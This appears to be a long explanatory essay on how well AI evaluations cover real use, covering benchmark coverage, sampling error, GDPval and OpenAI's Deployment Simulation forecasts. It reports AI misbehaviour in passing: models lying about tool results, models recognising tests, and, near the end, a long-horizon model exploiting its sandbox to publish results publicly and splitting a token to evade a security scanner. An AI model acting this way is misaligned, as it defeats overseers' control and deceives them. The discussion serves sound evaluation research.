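P_T keeps only the patterns of variation that the benchmarks in T span, and tr sums a table's diagonal entries, which here gives the total variance. In a suite of two benchmarks, choosing one gives 50% coverage if their scores are uncorrelated, 89% if the correlation is 0.8, and 100% if they are perfectly correlated. A suite of twelve copies of the same test would reach 100% once the tester chose one.

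Wang applied this to twelve well-known benchmarks and the 148 models in the top half of a larger group. Seven of the benchmarks were enough for 90% coverage, so running only those seven on new models could save money. However, which seven are chosen may not matter much. In a test on later models, seven benchmarks chosen for their coverage preserved the ranking about as well as seven random ones (Kendall's τ of 0.88 and 0.89, respectively). With only two benchmarks, the chosen ones did better (0.71 versus 0.53).

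The denominator is the variation in the suite's own scores. A subject unrelated to the twelve benchmarks adds nothing to it. Neither does a weakness that every model shares to the same degree, because it creates no differences between their scores. The denominator also depends on which models are compared. Wang estimates that the twelve benchmarks measure the equivalent of 2.1 independent dimensions across all 295 models, but 4.8 across the top half. Wang also writes in the preprint that "no deployment claim follows" from the results.

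In another experiment, Wang randomly split the suite into two halves of six benchmarks, 500 times. In 92% of the trials, a different model came first on each half. A developer could therefore test a model on every benchmark in one half and report full coverage, even though a different model would have come first on the other half.

### Published lists and visible gaps

HELM's 96.0%, the 100% for motorway time and Wang's 90% are exact shares of lists that somebody chose. Liang and colleagues defend making this choice openly. They contrast HELM with earlier benchmarks that were collections of datasets. For HELM, they first set out what they would ideally test and then selected part of it, so readers can see what they left out. The omissions they name include languages other than English, question answering in neglected English dialects and metrics for trustworthiness. Other researchers can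 dispute or extend the list. Neurohr and colleagues likewise write that an explicit list of relevant phenomena can make gaps visible but cannot guarantee completeness.

That is a good reason to publish a list, but it doesn't make a high percentage more meaningful. Extending a list lowers the percentage until somebody runs the new tests. If HELM had also listed Spanish versions of all 16 core scenarios without testing any models on them, its 96.0% would have fallen to 48.0%, even though readers would have known more about the gaps. A developer judged on the percentage has a reason to leave the Spanish versions off the list.

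A grid also shows gaps only along the dimensions its creators thought of. HELM includes language as a dimension, so the absence of Spanish is easy to see. But Liang and colleagues describe a language model as "a box that takes in text and generates text", and their scenarios have no dimension for actions, such as what an agent does with a password or a delete command. A reader looking for empty cells in HELM's grid would therefore not have found one for an agent that breaks into another company's server.

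### Design domains for narrow deployments

A company that uses a model for a single job can restore part of a design domain. Suppose an airline's assistant can only change, cancel or refund bookings. The airline's rules distinguish three kinds of ticket, three flight statuses (on time, delayed or cancelled) and whether the customer has proved their identity. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 cells, which a tester can list from the rulebook before running any tests. If the tester runs each cell several times with different wordings, 100% coverage means the airline has tried every combination its rules distinguish.

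The airline can also enforce the limits on what the assistant does. If the assistant has no tool for sending emails, it can't send one, whatever a customer writes.

Limiting what the assistant reads is much harder. A car can check its position on a map to tell whether it has left the motorway, but the assistant accepts any text. A customer may ask which medicines are safe to take before a flight, or paste in a message that contains hostile instructions. The airline can add a filter for messages outside the assistant's job, but somebody then has to test the filter against the same open-ended range of text. If 5,000 out of 100,000 messages are outside that job and the filter catches 99% of them, 50 still get through. Attackers can also keep rewording their messages until one gets through, whereas few drivers try to make an automated car crash.

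The developer of the model inside the assistant could combine lists like this one from all its customers, but the result would still be incomplete because some customers have not yet decided what to build.

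## Whether benchmarks sample a population

Benchmark results, like opinion poll results, often come as a percentage with an error bar. Whether this avoids the problem of incomplete lists depends on where the questions came from.

A population is the defined set of cases that a sample is meant to describe, such as everyone entitled to vote in an election. The sampling frame is the list or other source from which the pollster draws the sample, such as an electoral register, which may omit people who moved recently. In a random sample, chance decides which cases enter, and the pollster knows each case's probability of selection. A convenience sample consists of whatever cases were easy to get, such as the first 1,000 people to leave a railway station. A pollster can apply the margin-of-error formula to their answers, but the result leaves out the error from missing people who never take the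 train.

### The error bar on a score

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 benchmark questions correctly. The standard error of its 80% score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 80% score, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, this interval has to be about questions that the tester didn't ask. The tester has already asked all 500 benchmark questions, so the score on them has no sampling error, just as there is none in a poll of every voter.

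In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) asks researchers to suppose that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. Under that assumption, the score is an estimate of an underlying skill. He does not address whether any particular benchmark is a good one.

The supposition is useful in practice. For example, testers can use it to see that many error bars are too narrow because benchmark questions often come in groups. If the 500 questions were five questions on each of 100 passages, and the model got all five right or all five wrong every time, the tester would effectively have only 100 observations, and the interval would widen to between 72% and 88%. Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error for DROP, which has several questions about each passage, and almost doubled it for MGSM, which repeats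 the same mathematics questions in many languages. This correction accounts for similarity between questions, but it can't establish whether the 100 passages represent a larger population.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, NIST published a more explicit treatment, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. It separates two quantities that a single score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

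The two have different error bars because a score varies for two reasons. Let B be the variance that comes from differences between questions, since a model is more likely to answer some correctly than others. Let W be the variance between runs on the same question. With n questions and K runs of each, Miller's formulas lead to these standard errors:

Benchmark accuracy: √(W / (nK))

Generalized accuracy: √((B + W/K) / n)

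Three models that each score 80% on the 500 questions can therefore have very different margins of error, given here in percentage points:

| How the model behaves | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | Generalized accuracy, 1 run | Generalized accuracy, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 400 questions, always wrong on 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Half the variance comes from each source | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
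| Right 80% of the time on every question | 3.5 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

A tester can tell which row applies only by running each question more than once, but repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having asked these 500 questions instead of others. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that the usual calculation gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Two models may also differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set of similar questions.

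Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple model of this kind, the probability p of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and an 18% chance for one of difficulty 3. The statistician estimates a fixed ability for each model but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. The generalized accuracy is the model's average chance of a correct answer over the whole curve, including difficulties that no question in the benchmark has.

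Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it gave similar accuracies to a simple average but narrower intervals. This added precision depends on further assumptions, some of which the method offers ways to check.

An average score can hide differences in how results vary. According to NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables about penguins and the other about judging whether arguments are valid. Compared with the arguments task, results on the penguin task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. To get a better estimate, writing more questions would therefore help more for the penguin task, and extra runs would help more for the arguments task.

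The definition of generalized accuracy does not specify what counts as "similar". The bell curve describes the difficulty of unseen questions only if they resemble the ones in the benchmark, and the calculation is the same whatever the questions are about.

### Evidence that the questions are a sample

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt the theory that psychologists use to justify conclusions from test scores. They list three conditions that together allow a benchmark score to stand for performance on unseen cases. The test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. They call the second condition "not directly testable" and treat it as a guide to collecting data.

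A proper sampling frame makes the assumption much easier to defend. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2017 competition to predict how children's lives had turned out by age 15. Its data on 4,242 families came from a representative survey of births outside marriage in large US cities, and the organisers scored predictions against interviews they had not yet released. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider generalising from these scores to similar families well supported, but they warn against generalising to all teenagers because the families were poorer than average and adolescence is an unusually volatile time.

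Few language model benchmarks are drawn from a list of the whole population, as a survey of newborns can be drawn from a register of births. Their creators write questions, collect them from exams or search for ones that current models get wrong. Choosing 500 of these questions at random gives a random sample of the collection, but the collection itself may be a convenience sample of the subject.

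In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a famous benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, by imitating its original collection procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka report, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. ImageNet's test set has roughly 100 pictures for each of 1,000 classes, so the margin of error on a score is at most about 0.3 percentage points, far too small to account for the drop. Recht and colleagues attributed it to subtle differences in how they had collected the pictures. If people who were trying to sample the same population ended up with a different one, the prompts users write could differ from a benchmark's much more.

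The models kept their ranking, however, and several later studies also found stable rankings on other sets of pictures. This is the best evidence for reading benchmark scores broadly. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but only weak claims about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. Miller's statistics are also most helpful for comparing models. If two models score 80% and 84% on separate sets of 500 questions, the margin on the difference is 4.8 points, so the gap could be chance. If both answer the same 500 questions and their scores correlate at 0.5, the margin falls to 3.4 points.

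A hospital choosing between two models may need only their ranking, but to decide whether either is safe enough to use, it needs their error rates.

### From questions to a capability

Even a perfect random sample of questions may come from the wrong population. Raji and colleagues identified this problem of construct validity in "general" benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a thesis, argues that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Users care less about a model's score on a particular set of mathematics problems than about whether it can do the mathematics in their tax return.

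Kearns lists several reasons why scores can differ from capabilities. A model may have memorised questions from its training data, and the answer key may contain mistakes. Changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can also alter performance considerably.

Kearns proposes estimating capabilities from many benchmarks at once. In his statistical model, a language model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn produce its scores, with some measurement error. He fitted this statistical model to results from a public leaderboard, and it predicted scores on held-out tasks better than an existing method that derives capabilities from the scores without modelling measurement error. He also found that an approach borrowed from human intelligence testing, which leaves out size, tended to produce a "capability" that mostly reflected the language model's size.

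This supports using several benchmarks, and Kearns suggests that the law of large numbers should improve the estimate even if each benchmark has flaws. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between benchmarks. If the problems in every mathematics benchmark are clearly stated and have one correct answer, no number of benchmarks will show what a model does when a user forgets to mention half of their income.

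Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise hold that broader conclusions need stronger supporting conditions. They don't reject capability tests for language models, since people use these models for too many purposes to test every task separately, and a score informative about a wide range of tasks would be valuable.

### One request in several populations

Suppose a nurse asks a model, in Spanish, to convert a child's dose from milligrams to millilitres. The model scores 92% on medical questions, 99% on arithmetic and 88% on questions in Spanish. Her request belongs to all three populations, and it is unclear which score, if any, is the probability that she will get a correct answer.

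Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually raise it against the view that a probability is a frequency within some class of cases, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other major accounts of probability face versions of it. A narrower class, such as Spanish questions about children's doses, seems more relevant to the nurse but contains fewer test questions. The narrowest class contains only her request, for which there are no results.

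The problem is less serious for somebody responsible for many requests. The hospital can define its population as everything its staff ask in a year and aim for an acceptable error rate across all those requests. The nurse may still be using the model for one of the requests it handles worst. The developer supplies thousands of such customers and can't define one population of requests that would suit them all.

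### The universe in generalizability theory

Educational testers faced a similar difficulty long before language models. A pupil's essay mark depends on the question, the examiner and the day as well as on the pupil. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory to address this. The tester has to state a "universe" of admissible conditions, meaning all the questions, examiners and days that the tester would accept as equally good substitutes for the ones used. The pupil's universe score is the average mark the pupil would get across all of them. In a preliminary study, the tester estimates how much each kind of condition, called a facet, contributes to the variation in marks, then uses the result to design the exam.

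For a language model, the facets might include the questions, the instructions that accompany them and the graders. Suppose that replacing one set of instructions with another changes the model's 80% score with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the tester wants a conclusion about all acceptable instructions, the margin of error depends on the design:

| Design | Margin of error |
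|---|---|
| 500 questions, one set of instructions | 6.8 points |
| 5,000 questions, one set of instructions | 6.0 points |
| 500 questions, divided equally among ten sets of instructions | 4.0 points |

The usual error bar for 500 questions, 3.5 points, treats the instructions as fixed, so it leaves out how much scores vary from one set of instructions to another. Using more varied instructions would reduce the total uncertainty a lot without adding any questions, whereas asking ten times as many questions would barely reduce it.

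Generalizability theory makes clear what an error bar refers to, because the tester has to define the universe of possible observations before calculating anything. Freiesleben and Zezulka quote the testing theorist Michael Kane, who writes that interpretations of scores nearly always involve "some universe of generalization that goes beyond the observations actually made". But the tester can only measure the effect of a test condition, or "facet", by varying it. If every test consists of a single message in English, the data contain no information about the effect of a long conversation or another language. An exam board can also exclude questions that aren't on the syllabus, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model can't stop users from asking questions outside the defined universe.

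### GDPval and occupational statistics

Few benchmarks have tried as carefully to define a population as OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It was designed to measure performance on economically valuable work, so it starts from official US statistics.

Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and looked for "predominantly digital" occupations within them. They used a language model to label each task listed for an occupation in O\*NET, a US government database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. They then selected the qualifying occupations with the highest total wages, about five per sector. Workers in these 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

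Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, any necessary files and a finished piece of work for comparison. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation. Every task went through at least three human reviews.

The occupations therefore come from a real sampling frame. A reader can check why lawyers are included and plumbers are not, and can object to the 60% threshold. The tasks don't come from one, because nobody has a list of everything that American lawyers did last year. Experts chose what to write, and the reviewers came mainly from the same pool of experts. They gave the 220 released tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness. These ratings are informed judgement, but they can't replace random selection.

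Patwardhan and colleagues also report how much of O\*NET's lists the 220 tasks cover:

| What they count | Covered | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 25 | 35 | 71.4% |
| Work activities | 26 | 41 | 63.4% |
| Tasks | 208 | 1,470 | 14.15% |

The government's lists are independent of the tests, but the choice of list changes coverage by a factor of five.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that require communication with other people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The prompts also supply the full context, although finding out what needs doing is often part of a job. To see how much this mattered, they shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the relevant data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing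 context.

An average over GDPval also gives each occupation the same weight, however many people work in it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations but doesn't change this, and it describes the new set as "not a GDP-weighted sample". A reader who wants a figure for the whole economy would still have to supply the weights.

The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that graders judged at least as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Each of the 220 tasks had nine comparisons. The margin of error would be 2.2 points if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, and 6.6 points if the nine for each task always agreed. The right figure probably lies between these, or higher if tasks within an occupation resemble each other. Neither margin includes the error from letting experts choose the tasks.

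### Tests for rare misconduct

A tester can sometimes define a population for a capability such as preparing legal memos. A law firm could number all the memos it wrote last year, draw 200 at random and have a model write them again. The result would support a clear but narrow claim about the firm's memos from that year.

Rare misconduct is harder to sample this way. When experts reviewed GPT-5's failures on GDPval, they rated roughly 3% as catastrophic, a category that included both dangerous errors, such as a wrong diagnosis, and misconduct, such as recommending fraud. Even if the model had failed all 220 tasks, 3% would be fewer than seven failures. Testers who want to study deception or sabotage therefore write situations to provoke it, for example by giving an agent a target it can reach only by falsifying a record.

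A benchmark's failure rate depends on how the testers write and select its situations. Suppose they draft 1,000, and a model misbehaves in 20 of them, or 2%. Most of the drafts seem uninformative, so the testers build a benchmark from those 20 and a random 180 of the rest. If the model behaves the same way again, it fails 10% of the benchmark, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. This interval excludes the 2% rate for the original drafts, which were not a sample of real use either.

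Selection can also distort comparisons. Suppose a second model misbehaves in a different 20 of the same 1,000 drafts. About four of these would be among the 200 situations in the benchmark, so the second model would fail about 2% and seem five times safer than the first. A tester can avoid this by selecting situations without looking at any model's results, or by writing new ones after the selection.

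Testers can convert a failure rate on tests designed to provoke misconduct into a rate for users only if they know how often similar situations arise in use and whether the model behaves the same way in them. It may behave differently, particularly if it detects that the contrived situation is a test. Even without that information, the tests can show that a kind of misconduct is possible. If an agent falsifies a record in one realistic test, its developer has reason to investigate, whether or not the test represents ordinary use.

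## Past user traffic as the population

The developer of a popular chat assistant has a record of what people asked it, which most benchmark writers lack. That record is a proper sampling frame, so the developer can draw conversations from it at random instead of inventing test cases. This is the strongest answer to the claim that general-purpose models have no usable denominator, and software engineers were using a version of this method decades before chat assistants existed.

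### Operational profiles

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's operational profile as its inputs and their relative frequencies in use. The tester chooses test cases in proportion to those frequencies and records how long the program runs between failures. Testing and repairs continue until a statistical model shows, with a chosen level of confidence, that failures are rare enough. Musa and Ackerman say this method lets testers "sidestep" the vast number of possible inputs.

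In an example from Musa (1999), 15% of a telephone system's operations are fax calls, so fax calls get 15% of the test cases. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, points out that the approach also helps if a deadline cuts testing short, because the most-used operations have already had the most tests.

Forecasts of this kind can be accurate. Musa and Ackerman describe how Dennis Christenson of AT&T predicted failures in telephone switching software from 13 weeks of beta testing and his experience with earlier releases. The predicted failure rate was at most 13% too high for one release after two years in the field, and 5% too high for another after one year.

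The forecast can go wrong if use changes. Bell Labs' *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) attributes a gap between expected and measured reliability in a beta test to differences in the operational profile.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculates how large the effect can be. In his example, a program has a shared segment followed by two branches, each ten lines long. Testers send 99% of their runs down one branch and 1% down the other, but users then choose the two equally often. Bishop's upper limit on the failure rate rises by the average change in how often each segment runs:

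(1/1 + 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01) / 3 ≈ 17

If the testers had split their runs equally between the branches, which Bishop calls a "fair" test profile, the limit would have stayed the same even if users sent 99% of runs down one branch. The calculation assumes that faults are equally likely in every line and that failures rise in proportion to how often the faulty line runs. It also requires that testers can count how often each segment of the program runs. A language model's use doesn't divide among segments of code in this way, so the developer has no comparable way to correct for a change in use.

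### How Deployment Simulation works

A telephone company can list its operations and estimate how common each one is. Nobody has such a list for everything people ask ChatGPT. OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, samples the conversations directly instead. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They choose user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
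2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated system searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, they fix a set of grading instructions, and another language model applies them to the responses. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

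Williams and colleagues write that the method "largely decomposes coverage" into a sample-size problem and an auditing problem. A random sample contains each kind of request about as often as it occurs, so nobody has to foresee what users might ask. The developer still has to sample enough conversations to catch rare failures and has to recognise misbehaviour when it appears.

The method therefore produces a failure rate for a defined population, which is more useful than a percentage of a list. It simulates only one response per conversation. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several responses brought no meaningful improvement.

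### Forecasts and observed rates

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool results. They forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these cases, and a baseline of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour did so in 7. Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the baseline could only predict a tie.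 Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the baseline in 16.

The forecasts of exact rates were also informative. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate were 10 cases per 100,000 responses, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

A much simpler method did about as well, however. Before the GPT-5.4 results came in, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows three categories in which it beat the forecast of no change and three in which it lost, in cases per 100,000 responses:

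| Category | GPT-5.2 observed (the "no change" forecast) | GPT-5.4 simulated | GPT-5.4 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low. It also predicted a decrease, but the rate more than tripled from one model to the next.

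Williams and colleagues note that the simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that much in all 11, and a developer can't identify those categories in advance. Yet a forecast of no change can never predict a new problem. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, which is the kind of information a developer needs before a release.

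The registration was not entirely prospective, because Williams and colleagues improved the simulation and updated the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. They later corrected two errors that had favoured their method. One was in the difficult-prompts baseline, and after correcting it they no longer treated their win over that baseline as confirmatory (p = 0.047).

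The forecast and the observed rate it is compared with both depend on the same grading model, given the same instructions. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception in both cases, the forecast still looks accurate. For the misalignment categories, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, so the method could miss deception by a future model whose reasoning is less legible.

There is less evidence on the auditing problem. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of simulated responses would have found it before release. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic from this period, so the evidence for the audit comes from a single, fairly common behaviour.

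### Tests that models recognise

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites an example from the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw the model reason about being tested so much that, on Ivanov's reading, Apollo could not properly assess its alignment.

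Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour, without telling it where they came from, and asked whether each was a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests, depending on the test. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

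A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily reason about being tested while taking it. In a set of tests for scheming, 26.8% of GPT-5.2's reasoning records included a mention of being evaluated. In programming and mathematics tests, none included a mention of being evaluated for alignment, although the model could identify those tests almost perfectly. The rate was 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in simulated ones.

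The simulated rate may be lower because tool errors and unexpected file changes were rarer in the simulation than they are with real tools. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one commenter says that these events tend to make models suspect a test.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

A developer can replay a chat with little more than its text, but an agent's next step may depend on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. The developer also can't safely let an unreleased model repeat the work on live systems, because it might delete files or leak data.

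Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees who had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original trajectory, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

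To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same conversation and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 itself, misbehaviour rates were also similar to the real ones.

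This is good evidence that simulation can work for agents, at least in a familiar setting. However, the judge and the simulator were based on the same model, and a different judge might detect flaws that GPT-5.4 misses. The trajectories came only from work where OpenAI had a complete copy of the code. Williams and colleagues add that the original trajectory is less helpful when the new model takes a very different path. They also used the method to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour, but the comparison with real rates was for GPT-5.4.

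### Whose traffic counts

The main study, by Williams and colleagues, covered only part of the use of OpenAI's models. It included ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build products on its models. It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons.

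The population excludes questions from a nurse whose hospital uses the model through the API, and from a lawyer who uploads a contract. The forecasts may hold for these users, but the sample cannot confirm that. OpenAI could run separate simulations for some of these groups, as it did for its own coding agents, and a company with enough traffic could do the same for its own product.

Sampling messages uniformly also gives more weight to people who write more. Somebody who sends 1,000 messages a month counts as much as 1,000 people who send one each.

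Outsiders cannot repeat the main study because its conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older models. The researchers had three GPT-5-series models write new final responses to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less often, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, only a little better than chance.

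### Changes in use after release

WildChat is also a test of how quickly past traffic goes out of date. People used ChatGPT differently two or three years earlier, yet most categories had average errors of less than threefold. The exact mix of requests may therefore matter less than expected for ordinary conversation.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts support this conclusion. Williams and colleagues separated how much changing requests affected the forecasts from how much an unrealistic simulation distorted them. To measure the first effect, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor's users and on conversations from its own users, and compared the results. To measure the second, they compared the simulated results for GPT-5.4's own users with its real rates.

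The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including most of the 21-fold miss. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so use changed little enough between these two releases for useful forecasts. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since addressed this difference.

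Even so, a forecast from one period may not apply to another. For the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation. Sampling only the most recent traffic might reduce the error but would miss seasonal patterns.

The evidence is much weaker for new kinds of use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that forecasts based on WildChat were worst where use had changed most, particularly for misbehaviour connected with agents. It reports errors in six such categories about 37 times those in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's average error of 3.6-fold for a group of eight categories that includes all six, but a separate statistical measure also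 showed significantly worse forecasts. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Past requests also reflect what people thought the old model could do. A user who knows that an assistant loses track of a task after ten minutes won't ask it to reorganise a company's accounts overnight. When a better model appears, that request may become common, but sampling old conversations won't find it, however large the sample. Williams and colleagues accept this limit and warn against taking their results as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

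OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a change. The company let some employees use a new model trained to work for very long periods, and the model soon behaved in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment they ran in, but the new one often kept looking for a way out. In one case, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could publish its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only to an internal channel. In another, it split a password-like token in two to get it past a security scanner.

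OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents and later restored limited use with closer monitoring. The post doesn't say whether Deployment Simulation was one of the tests that missed the behaviour, so the incidents are not direct evidence that the method failed. They do show why conversations with less persistent models may not reliably predict how more persistent ones behave. OpenAI responded by collecting traffic from the new model itself, in a setting where the company could intervene. This gave OpenAI a relevant sample, but only after the model had started acting on real systems.

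### Attackers

An operational profile is based on the assumption that inputs are selected at random, which Musa and Ackerman state explicitly. The assumption is reasonable for telephone calls because callers don't choose numbers in order to crash the exchange, but attackers do choose inputs to make a system fail.

Suppose a strange sentence makes an airline's assistant reveal other customers' bookings, and customers would type it by accident once in a trillion messages. A random sample of a million messages will almost certainly miss it, so the estimated failure rate will be close to zero. If somebody posts the sentence online, thousands of people may send it the same afternoon. The estimate was correct for the old traffic, but the sentence became common because it worked. Once the airline blocks it, attackers will switch to something else.

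Attackers target the weaknesses of a particular model, so the distribution of attacks depends on the model under test. Past traffic includes attacks, but people designed them for an earlier model, and replaying them does not adapt them to the new one. Deployment Simulation also stops after one response, whereas a real attacker would read that response and try again. An agent faces the same problem with websites, because somebody can write a page specifically to mislead it.

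Usage frequencies still help with common misuse. Many people make simple requests for hateful or violent content, and if those requests are similar each month, a developer can forecast how often the new model will comply. Usage frequencies are least useful when one successful attempt is enough to cause serious harm, for example when an agent has access to a company's entire customer database.

OpenAI therefore describes Deployment Simulation as a complement to red teaming. Red teamers can report how much effort they spent, such as 200 hours of work by three specialists without a successful attack. That figure would help the airline judge how well protected it is against attackers with similar skills and resources, but it doesn't measure what share of possible attacks the red teamers tried.

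## Estimating the failures that tests did not show

Even if a developer can test on independent conversations drawn from exactly the distribution that its users will produce, the tests can still miss a failure just because it is rare. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people now use these models so widely that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent after release.

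### The rule of three

A tester who sees no failures can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. As in the search for missing traffic scenarios, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ if each fails with probability p. The tester finds the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but if it were above 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

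The table applies this to a model that fails once in 10 million conversations:

| Tests | Chance that the tests show the failure | Failures per 10 million conversations that a clean run cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 30 |
| 10 million | 63% | 3 |
| 30 million | 95% | 1 |

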